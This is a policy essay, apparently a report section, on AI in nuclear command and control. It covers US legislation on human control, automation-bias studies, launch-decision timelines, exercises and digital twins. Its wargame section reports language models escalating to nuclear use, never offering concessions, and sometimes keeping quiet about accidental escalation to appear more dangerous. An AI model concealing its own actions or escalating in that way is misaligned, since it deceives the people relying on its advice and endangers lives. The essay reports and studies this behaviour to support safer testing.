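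Congress added a provision on AI and nuclear weapons to the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets American defence policy. Under its statement of policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA's database of AI laws). This is narrower than the posture review because it covers the execution of a decision but not the information behind it. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The provision contains no test, deadline or penalty.

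By contrast, Biden and Xi issued a joint statement in Lima in November 2024 on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats this as the same policy as section 1638, but the statement covers making the decision, while Congress wrote section 1638 to cover carrying it out. The joint statement can reassure each government about the other, which no American law can do, but neither government can verify that the other is complying.

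Joint promises may also need renewal when leaders change. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked President Trump to secure a human-control commitment from Xi. They evidently did not think the Lima statement had settled the matter. Their letter described human involvement as a principle that already governs American policy, and that principle would still apply whatever Xi replied.

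American policy has since moved towards faster adoption as well as tighter limits. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. Many speed up adoption, though the act also requires senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on evaluating AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised to put leading models on "every unclassified and classified network" in his department, according to Lawfare. Taken literally, that would include the networks that serve nuclear command. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command wrote that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission, according to Daryl Kimball's speech in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A year earlier, his predecessor was still writing about the gap that remained before adoption.

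In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House, so the prohibition was not yet law then.

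Small differences in wording could change which uses of AI are banned. Senator Elissa Slotkin's separate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. That might outlaw software that chooses the route for a valid presidential order, as Major General Neuman has suggested. The committee's wording would probably permit it, because the president would already have made the decision.

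| Use of AI | US posture review (2022) | Section 1638 (2024) | US-China statement (2024) | Senate committee draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a missile warning | Human in the loop, if the step is "critical" | Allowed, with a general call for care | Not covered | Outside the nuclear ban |
| Choosing nuclear targets | Human in the loop, if the step is "critical" | No specific limit | Not covered | Outside the nuclear ban |
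| Deciding to use a nuclear weapon | President decides | Assumes that the president decides | Human control | AI prohibited |
| Validating and carrying out the order | Human in the loop, if the step is "critical" | Human action needed to carry it out; AI must not compromise validation | Not covered | Unclear |

The other nuclear-armed states have published less. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but sets no rule for AI. India's 2003 doctrine gives the decision to civilian political leaders and predates the debate about AI. Pakistan has a National Command Authority but has not published a full doctrine, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, by contrast, provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This could mean a launch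 by a computer or by officers acting on orders given in advance, and the ambiguity may be deliberate if the aim is to deter an attack on the leadership.

### Testing whether the human is in control

A human in the loop may be an officer who spends thirty seconds confirming whatever is on the screen. To rule this out, a government could set four requirements and test them in drills:

- The officer knows which assessments come from AI. After a drill, testers can ask the officer to mark each statement in the briefing as sensor data, human judgement or a model's output. They should do the same with the president's advisers, because a label is easily lost when someone shortens a message.
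- The officer sees how confident the model is. When it gives a probability of 90%, it should be right about nine times in ten on recorded and simulated events. There is no such record for real nuclear attacks, and the display should make that clear.
- The officer can challenge the assessment, which means having access to the raw data and to an analyst who has not seen the model's answer.
- The officer has the time and authority to reject it. Testers can time the whole check, and then follow the rejected warning to see whether the officer's objection reaches the next level with it.

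Testers also need to measure how well officers use this freedom. Suppose the model is wrong in 20 of 40 drills. An officer who rejects 18 of the wrong assessments and only 2 of the correct ones is a useful check on the model. An officer who rejects 18 of the wrong assessments but also 17 of the correct ones simply distrusts the model, and would probably dismiss a real attack. A test that counted only the errors caught would give both officers the same score.

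Such tests produce small samples. An officer who caught all 20 errors could still have a true miss rate of about one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. A command would need to pool results across many crews before drawing conclusions, and it should put the model's errors into otherwise ordinary drills so that crews don't expect them.

Some American proposals come close to these requirements. Under the Senate committee's draft, AI and autonomous systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, provide enough monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work against adaptive adversaries, though the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association notes. These rules would ensure that operators have a working way to stop a system, but an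 officer with four minutes left might still not use it.

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require senior approval before any "high-consequence" AI application went into operation. An official ranked no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it met conditions including realistic testing, a record of known limitations, procedures for overriding the system, a fallback if it fails, logs for later investigation, and training. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment in each category, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

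Under the bill, the defense secretary would decide whether to designate a model that assesses missile warnings as a high-consequence use. The bill's definition of such uses mentions anything related to nuclear command, control and communications, but the only nuclear uses the secretary *must* designate are selecting targets and executing a launch or detonation. Congress could require the designation of warning models by adding "assessing a nuclear attack" to the mandatory categories.

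The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. An agreement would be necessary to bind a rival, but a government can find out whether its own officers can overrule a machine by running drills and recording the results.

### How readily people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, they could receive a recommendation attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

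Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI might therefore move a command's officers from mild distrust to overconfidence. The study did not test the effect of training, since it measured only what people already knew. Its participants were also members of the public with no experience of a warning centre.

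In another experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked more than 500 people to imagine operating an armed drone and to classify briefly glimpsed targets as enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

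The participants had reason to change their answers, since the images were ambiguous and they could not have known that the advice was random. An officer with years of practice on one system would know more about its faults. But warning officers would share one of the participants' difficulties, because they would rarely learn whether a model had been right about anything resembling a real attack. Experience therefore might not correct their trust in it.

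Professionals make such errors too. In a flight simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998), airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of its Aegis air-defence system. The Army relied much more on automatic operation, while the Navy kept its crews more closely involved. Both findings suggest that a command can reduce automation bias through its own rules and training.

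Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites a more recent case from conventional war as an example of what can follow when nobody adequately verifies the underlying intelligence. In February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in that war. The strike is weaker evidence of automation bias, because bad intelligence can also mislead a human analyst.

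None of these experiments tested serving nuclear officers under the pressure of an incoming attack. A state could fill part of that gap itself, since it has the officers and simulators.

### A launch-under-attack decision, minute by minute

The time available for this checking is shortest when a president wants to launch before incoming warheads land. The schedule below assumes a land-based missile with a flight time of 30 minutes, the Congressional Research Service's round figure. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated that the first warning assessment would take about three minutes and that missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after a president's order. The other intervals are assumptions, chosen to fit the service's estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

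| Step | Minutes after the enemy's launch | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the rockets | 0–1 | Almost nothing |
| Officers make a first assessment | 1–4 | Might save a minute or two; could cost time if officers and model disagree |
| Radars confirm the attack and the emergency conference assembles | 4–13 | Can't bring missiles into radar view any sooner; could prepare the briefing meanwhile |
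| The president hears the options and decides | 13–22 | Could shorten the briefing, but raises questions about where the assessment came from |
| The order goes out and missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | Might save seconds through faster routing |
| Safety margin before the warheads arrive | 27–30 | Nothing |

Some of the software for the early steps is in development. According to Agahi, in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was working on a tool for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also detect when a strange reading comes from a faulty sensor. These tools would help most in the three minutes when officers try to explain an alarm.

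Suppose software saves a minute and a half on the first assessment and two minutes on preparing the conference, giving the president twelve and a half minutes instead of nine. If the president spends two of those minutes asking why the model's confidence is so high and whether anyone has checked the assessment without the model, the net gain is a minute and a half. The questions would be worth the time, but a command that counts only the minutes saved will overestimate the benefit and may be tempted to discourage them.

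People other than the president may also use the time saved. Kimball warns that the faster pace of operations that AI allows may endanger human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision. If planners know that software can deliver options faster, they may ask for more options. A war plan could prevent this by setting a latest time for the president to join the conference, and moving it earlier whenever new software shortens the work that comes before.

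A missile from a nearby submarine has a flight time of 15 minutes. Transmission, launch and safety margin take up the same eight minutes, so the president must decide by minute 7. The first assessment ends at minute 4, which leaves three minutes for radar confirmation, the conference and the decision. No plausible software could make that enough time for careful deliberation.

AI may save far more time in a regional war than in a surprise attack, though time is usually less scarce in a regional war. The hours that General Cotton hoped to save were probably spent writing new plans during a crisis, because the options for responding to a surprise attack are mostly prepared beforehand.

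### Three ways to gain time alone

A state can gain much more time than software offers by dropping the requirement that its missiles leave before the enemy's warheads arrive.

One way to give leaders more time to decide is to stop relying on launch under attack. The president would tell planners to assume that the country will absorb a first strike before retaliating, and to make sure that enough forces would survive to do so. The United States took a step in this direction in 2013, when the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning. The administration considered a surprise disarming attack very unlikely, but it told the Pentagon to keep the ability to launch under attack.

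The deterrence objection is that an enemy may be more tempted to destroy missiles in vulnerable silos if it believes they will stay in the ground. But an attacker who assigned two warheads to each of 400 American silos would use 800 warheads and still face retaliation from submarines at sea. This answer is much weaker for a state with few or no submarines at sea, which might have to build mobile or better-protected forces before it could safely give up launching on warning.

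A state can also make this change without announcing it. The missiles would still be able to launch, so a rival would still have to plan for that, but the president would no longer have to decide within nine minutes. A secret change wouldn't reassure the rival, but that isn't the purpose of the measure. The main weakness is that a frightened president could return to the old option during a crisis, so commanders would have to rehearse waiting as seriously as they rehearse launching.

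A state can also gain decision time by de-alerting its missiles. Crews might lock a switch open inside each silo or store warheads separately from missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days. This gives more protection than a change of plan because a panicked president could not reverse it in a few minutes. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with the land-based missiles due for retirement under a new treaty, without waiting for Moscow to reciprocate. The bombers did not return to continuous alert, which shows that a one-sided reduction can last. But the Cold War was ending, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen in a tense rivalry.

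The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that both sides might race to re-alert in a crisis. A state that has de-alerted may want to restore its missiles as soon as trouble starts. Its rival may read this as preparation for an attack and strike before the missiles are ready. Or the state may hold back for fear of provoking its rival, and stay exposed for longer than it intended.

A can answer this objection by making sure its ability to retaliate does not depend on winning the race to restore alert. If its submarines at sea stay ready, A has little need to rush its silo missiles back to high alert, and B gains little by destroying them early. A could also lower the alert of only part of the silo force and secretly vary which part. However, keeping just a few missiles at low alert would add almost no safety, since a mistaken order could still launch the others. De-alerting works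 best for a state that could manage without its land-based missiles, and such a state might reasonably question whether to keep them.

US law now makes it harder to take land-based missiles off alert. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025) reports that the final fiscal 2026 defence bill adopted a House provision restricting money for cutting deployed land-based missiles below 400 or lowering their alert levels. The House Armed Services Committee had described the provision as a ban on using that year's funds for either purpose. Congress also wrote a minimum missile inventory into permanent law. A president would therefore have to persuade Congress before de-alerting the silos, but could still change the guidance on when to launch, so giving up reliance on launch under attack is the easier of the two measures for the United States.

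The remaining way is to delay any action that cannot be undone. At minute 13 of the schedule, the president could move to a safer place, send bombers into the air, and check communications with the submarines, all of which can be reversed. The missiles would stay in their silos until sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions on the ground, which would also show whether the warning was real. A false alarm would then waste some fuel and cause half an hour of distress.

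The objection here is decapitation, meaning that the president might be dead at minute 31 or unable to reach the forces. A government can prepare for this by keeping a legitimate successor elsewhere with working communications. It could instead authorise commanders in advance to retaliate if they lose contact, but this increases the danger of unauthorised use. Giving the same task to software would remove the human decision that the arrangement was meant to protect.

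Some reversible steps may also look threatening, since a rival who sees bombers taking off cannot tell whether the president intends to wait. A government can reduce this risk by putting the least visible steps first in its plan. Moving the president and testing the link to the submarines would come before any step a satellite could photograph.

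## Exercises and wargames that include AI

A plan to delay irreversible steps is of little use if nobody has practised it, and an officer who has never overruled a machine in a drill may not do so in a crisis. Durkalec and colleagues want governments to hold regular nuclear exercises designed mainly to explore how combinations of new technologies affect decisions and operations. They also want wargames, table-top exercises and simulations to cover nuclear escalation involving such combinations.

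The executive summary words the proposal differently, calling for "greater reliance" on the new systems in nuclear exercises. A command could satisfy that wording by using AI in every drill without ever simulating an AI failure. The longer version is a better guide because it treats the technology as something to investigate.

### Four kinds of exercise

A live command exercise uses real headquarters, crews and communications to respond to an imaginary crisis. STRATCOM began its annual exercise, Global Thunder 27, on 22 October 2026, using E-6B command aircraft and B-52 bombers, according to International Business Times UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s* (2026). In a table-top exercise, officials talk through a scripted crisis. A wargame has opposing sides whose choices affect each other, and rules or umpires decide the results. In a computer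 simulation, software plays every side and can repeat the crisis thousands of times.

| Type | What it can reveal about AI | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Live command exercise | Whether a tool works on real equipment, and whether crews can carry on without it | How leaders would choose if they believed the attack was real |
| Table-top exercise | Gaps in procedure, such as confusion about who may overrule the tool | How an opponent would exploit the tool |
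| Wargame | How each side reacts to the other's moves and technology | How likely any outcome is, unless many teams play |
| Computer simulation | Rare combinations of events | Anything the designers left out |

A single wargame can change policymakers' minds. Proud Prophet, an American game played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that devastated the world. The result shook the players and, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), helped turn American policymakers against the belief that they could control nuclear escalation. The game could not show how likely such an outcome was, but it made the possibility harder for planners to dismiss.

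Wargames can estimate probabilities only if they are repeated under controlled conditions. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that most of the wargames it reviewed that claimed this rigour had not quantified statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or run enough control games. Games also push players towards action in a way that real life does not, as the paper notes, because people who have given up a day to play a crisis expect something to happen.

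### A sample exercise

The following exercise combines features of a table-top and a wargame. It is set during a regional war, when officials already put the chance of a nuclear attack that day at one in a thousand. As in the earlier calculations, a satellite system and a radar each detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on one day in a thousand.

The satellites detect heat and report twelve missile launches, but the heat comes from burning fuel depots. The radar is degraded and provides almost no evidence either way. The AI warning tool has a hidden fault. When radar data are missing, it uses the satellite data to estimate where the missiles should be, displays the estimates as radar tracks, and counts them as independent confirmation. It therefore shows a 99.9% chance of attack, when the evidence supports only about 50%.

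1. At minute 1, the satellites report the launches.
2. At minute 4, the tool displays its 99.9% figure and the words "two sensors agree".
3. At minute 6, a routine maintenance message mentions that the radar is sending partial data.
4. From minute 9, any officer who phones the radar station learns that its operators have no tracks of their own and can't rule out an attack.
5. At minute 13, the person playing the leader joins the conference and hears the options, which include launching at once, taking reversible steps and waiting.
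6. At minute 22, the leader must decide.
7. At minute 30, nothing lands, and the organisers explain the fault.

Some teams should play the same crisis without the tool, so that the organisers can tell its effect from the effect of a frightening scenario. Other teams should face a real attack that the tool reports correctly. The organisers would record:

- the chance of attack that each player writes down before seeing the tool's figure, after seeing it, and just before the decision
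- how long it takes anyone to ask where the radar tracks came from
- whether the leader learns that the radar is degraded, and in what words
- what the leader orders, and whether the order is reversible

A team that finds the fault should finish with an estimate near 50% that the attack is real, not near zero. Scoring teams only by the outcome would reward a player who was certain that the alarm was false, even though that player was right by luck and would have been just as certain if the missiles had been real.

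The exercise would need more teams than most commands are used to. If leaders ordered a launch in 7 of 10 teams with the AI tool and 3 of 10 without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The organisers would need around 24 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Few governments can spare that many senior officials, but they can use deputies and retired officers. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a series of wargames run as an experiment with players who had at least ten years of national security experience.

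### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to use large language models as wargame players, since software can play as many games as they need. Two studies from 2024 tested models that are now several generations old. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries. All five showed some initial escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear action, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis that offered no nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

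In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both players acted simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing any nuclear-level action with a more severe one, and only the player who chose the action would know about the replacement.

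Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No player chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
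| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The figures for all-out war include accidental escalation. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less severe action, which the accident rule escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

The most striking result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A test without deadlines would have made the model look safe. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario.

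*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country and the wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses and threatened it in 8% to 22%.

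GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, which makes the contrast with Payne's 95% less puzzling. A single benchmark answer is not comparable with a whole game, which gives a player many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If a player had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn, it would use a nuclear weapon in about 36% of 22-turn games (the average length without a deadline) and about 20% of 11-turn games (the average with one). GPT-5.2's 17% rate without a deadline is compatible with the restraint it showed in the benchmark, but its 100% rate with a deadline is not, so something in those games changed its behaviour.

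### How rules and wording shape the results

League and Dawson ran a smaller experiment that points to one possible cause. AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one country received additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. League and Dawson then told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

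League and Dawson suggest that AI escalation may come more from the game's objectives than from the model's character. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute it to training texts that contain much about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about backing down. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs of three versions cannot settle the question. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and either difference could explain the results.

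The rules of Payne's game give some support to the idea that objectives matter. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. If A continued a conventional offensive while B used a tactical nuclear weapon, B gained ground, and B would have gained more if A had offered a concession. Judged by territory alone, a more severe action nearly always did better, whatever the opponent did. Nuclear fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count dead civilians. The players saw descriptions of the actions without the underlying numbers, but they could see the results of earlier turns.

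Under those rules, the complete absence of concessions may be due more to the scoring than to the models. Payne finds it puzzling and suggests that training may make capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A version of the game that rewarded both sides for ending the crisis would help separate these explanations.

The scoring also determines how a wargame can end. Every contest in Payne's tournament produced a winner. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations that rarely produced a decisive victory and usually ended in stalemate, a pause, or bargaining amid severe damage.

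Small changes to a question can change a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States in the same situations. Part of that gap may be sensible because countries have different doctrines. A quarter of the reviewed answers for China, for example, referred to its no-first-use policy. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8 percentage points but had no significant effect on most models. Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

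Models sometimes gave different answers even when the question was unchanged. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not know whether the model would answer differently if asked again.

These results do not predict what a government would do. Cabinet members disagree with one another, officials can delay an order, allies can object, and all of them could die if they are wrong. Payne gave each model the biography of a single leader and described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions for comparison. Newer models have also replaced the ones Payne tested, as he expected.

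The studies are more relevant to the narrower question of how a particular AI adviser would behave. A government can test the exact version it plans to use, with its own instructions and documents, by asking it the same question many times and adding a deadline half the time. If the advice varies between waiting and making a nuclear threat, officials learn something important about the tool without needing any information about their rival.

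### Finding escalation paths that planners would miss

A simulated crisis can be useful even if governments would not usually behave that way, because a single plausible chain of events may be enough to reveal a weakness in a plan. In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) argues that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", but insists that responsible governments cannot hand a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons. Payne also considers simulation a powerful tool for exploring crises, provided that researchers calibrate it against what is known about human reasoning.

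Planners could examine at least two paths from his games. In one, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted its opponent's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2, facing certain defeat at the deadline, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A state that plans to finish a war quickly could ask whether its own timetable would put an opponent in GPT-5.2's position.

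The other path begins with an accident in which the software makes a player's action more severe than intended. Players sometimes kept quiet about the mistake and used it to appear more dangerous. Planners usually worry about whether a rival will believe an explanation of an accident, and may give less thought to a rival that chooses not to explain its own.

A model can produce hundreds of such stories in a day, and many will be worthless. It would be sensible to have experts discard the implausible ones and replay the rest with human teams. RUSI's commentary describes a similar approach. The AI simulations it reports placed nuclear use most often where the stakes were critical but not existential, and table-top exercises and political-military analysis led to similar conclusions.

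Agreement between language models and human experts is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. The models learn from the same books on strategy as the experts, so both may repeat the same mistaken assumption. A path that surprises the experts and still looks plausible after they try to refute it is more useful than one they already expected.

Military interest in these uses is growing. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a top Air Force official said on 30 November that AI would transform military wargames in the coming years. STRATCOM has said more publicly about AI in planning, which General Cotton wanted to use to produce options faster, than about AI in exercises, though its deterrence symposium in the summer of 2026 gave outside researchers a chance to discuss AI in nuclear command with practitioners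 (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some progress continues in areas such as cybersecurity for nuclear command. This seems to conflict with the STRATCOM commander's statement three months earlier that AI was integral to his command's mission. They could both be true if the command mainly uses AI for analysis and planning around the nuclear systems. In that case, exercises that add AI only to the warning centre would miss the places where officers already rely on it.

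### Digital twins

A digital twin is a virtual model of a real system that updates as new data arrive. Engineers developed the idea for manufacturing, where a twin can show how a machine is wearing out. *Using digital twins to navigate uncertainty* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, proposes a digital twin for nuclear decision making. The brief builds on Bianco and Paul's self-assessment framework.

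The network and an Australian partner, the AI and Cyber Futures Institute, tested an early prototype with experts from several countries between October 2024 and February 2025. The prototype reproduced parts of high-level decision making so that the experts could look for triggers of escalation, assess AI-driven warnings and practise countering false information. Pogrebna and colleagues consider crisis escalation one of its most valuable applications. They also want users to replay events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis with one element changed, for example the quality of the intelligence.

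These are early claims about a basic prototype. The brief describes what a large-scale version could do, but its preliminary findings do not show that officials who used the prototype made better decisions than those who used an ordinary table-top exercise. Comparing the two would be fairly cheap.

A more basic problem is that a twin needs data from the thing it copies. A government could supply data on the state of its radars and communications links, but it has none on how its leader behaves in a nuclear war, so that part of the model would still rely on assumptions, however often the other parts were updated. Replays of history have a similar weakness. The brief attributes the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to a misread radar, but the warning came from satellites, so users of a twin built on that description would learn about the wrong fault.

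Pogrebna and colleagues acknowledge that a nuclear-armed state might use a twin to improve its plans for fighting a war, and that rivals might suspect it of doing so. They recommend that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states hold talks on responsible use. They also recommend that each state begin discussing internally whether a twin would suit its own decision making, a step a government can take alone.

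### Training data on live displays

In a digital twin, information flows both ways between the model and the outside world. For nuclear warning, such a connection could be dangerous, because simulated attacks have reached live displays before. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario running on a computer connected to the operational warning system. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, and fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no missiles. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate facility.

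AI could make a similar mix-up harder to recognise. Engineers have to train warning models partly on simulated attacks, so if a simulation leaked into the live system, the model might classify it with very high confidence as a real attack. Training also creates more copies of realistic attack data, in more places.

The safest remedy is to run exercises and train models on physically separate computers that have no route to operational displays. Live command exercises can't be separated as completely because they are meant to use the real network, so every simulated message in them needs a label that officers can see and software cannot remove. The officers in 1979 avoided the error by asking the sensor sites directly, and crews should keep practising that check even if a tool appears to make it unnecessary.

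### Exercises that look like preparations for war

A rival may also mistake an exercise for real preparations to attack. In November 1983, NATO headquarters practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which included new message formats and periods of radio silence. Soviet forces responded by raising the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising NATO's alert in return.

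How close this came to war is still disputed. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". American intelligence analysts had judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth. The disagreement is about whether the aircraft alert reflected fear among Soviet leaders or precautions by their military. The sceptics have a strong case that Moscow was not about to attack, but American officials did not know that at the time and were still arguing about it seven years later.

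Exercises with AI may look similarly unfamiliar to a rival. If software speeds up the flow of orders or reroutes messages, a rival's analysts, or their own software, could see a pattern that no earlier exercise had produced. The Russian news outlet Vesti (2026) reported STRATCOM's statement that Global Thunder 27 was routine and not a response to world events, so the reassurance at least reached the Russian press. Such statements, like advance notice, work only if the rival believes them. A state acting alone can try out new tools in closed simulators first, then bring them into live exercises one at a time, without adding bomber flights or other visible activity on the same day.

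### Exercises that flatter the tool

Durkalec and colleagues expect a leader's use of decision-support tools late in a war to depend on experience with them earlier in the same war. Experience in exercises probably matters too, but it can be misleading. Most nuclear drills include a simulated attack because crews have to practise responding to one. In a programme of such drills, a warning tool that always reported an attack would have a perfect record. Outside exercises, under the invented figures used earlier, there would be about a thousand false alarms for each real attack, and the tool would wrongly report all of those false alarms as attacks.

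An exercise can make an AI tool look more reliable than it is, even if nobody cheats. Organisers have limited time with senior officials and don't want a software fault to disrupt the exercise, so they may write a scenario without the data gaps and contradictory reports that are most likely to make the tool fail. The officials then remember the tool as always right. The problem is worse if the supplier helps write the scenario.

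A command can give crews a more accurate sense of an AI warning tool's reliability by including many drills with false alarms and some in which nothing happens. It should keep the tool's supplier away from the script and show crews afterwards every point at which the tool was wrong, including errors that didn't affect the outcome. It should not count success in a training exercise as evidence for buying the tool, because scenarios that teach crews to respond to an attack rarely test whether software can recognise one.

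## Keeping warning, communication and command working under failure and attack

An exercise may show that a crew cannot work without its software, but fixing that weakness requires changes to equipment, staffing or procedures. Such changes make up resilience, the last of the four families of unilateral measures. Durkalec and colleagues name six functions that a nuclear-armed state should be able to maintain under failure or attack, but leave the choice of countermeasures to governments. The table pairs each function with a threat from new technology and a possible defence.

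| Function | Threat | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sustaining the decision process | A cyberattack disables the software that prepares a leader's options | Printed options, and staff who can brief from them |
| Consulting allies | A deepfake of an allied leader demands a nuclear response | Code words agreed in advance, and a return call on another line |
| Gathering information | An attacker blinds satellites or corrupts a shared AI model | Sensors whose data reach officers by separate routes |
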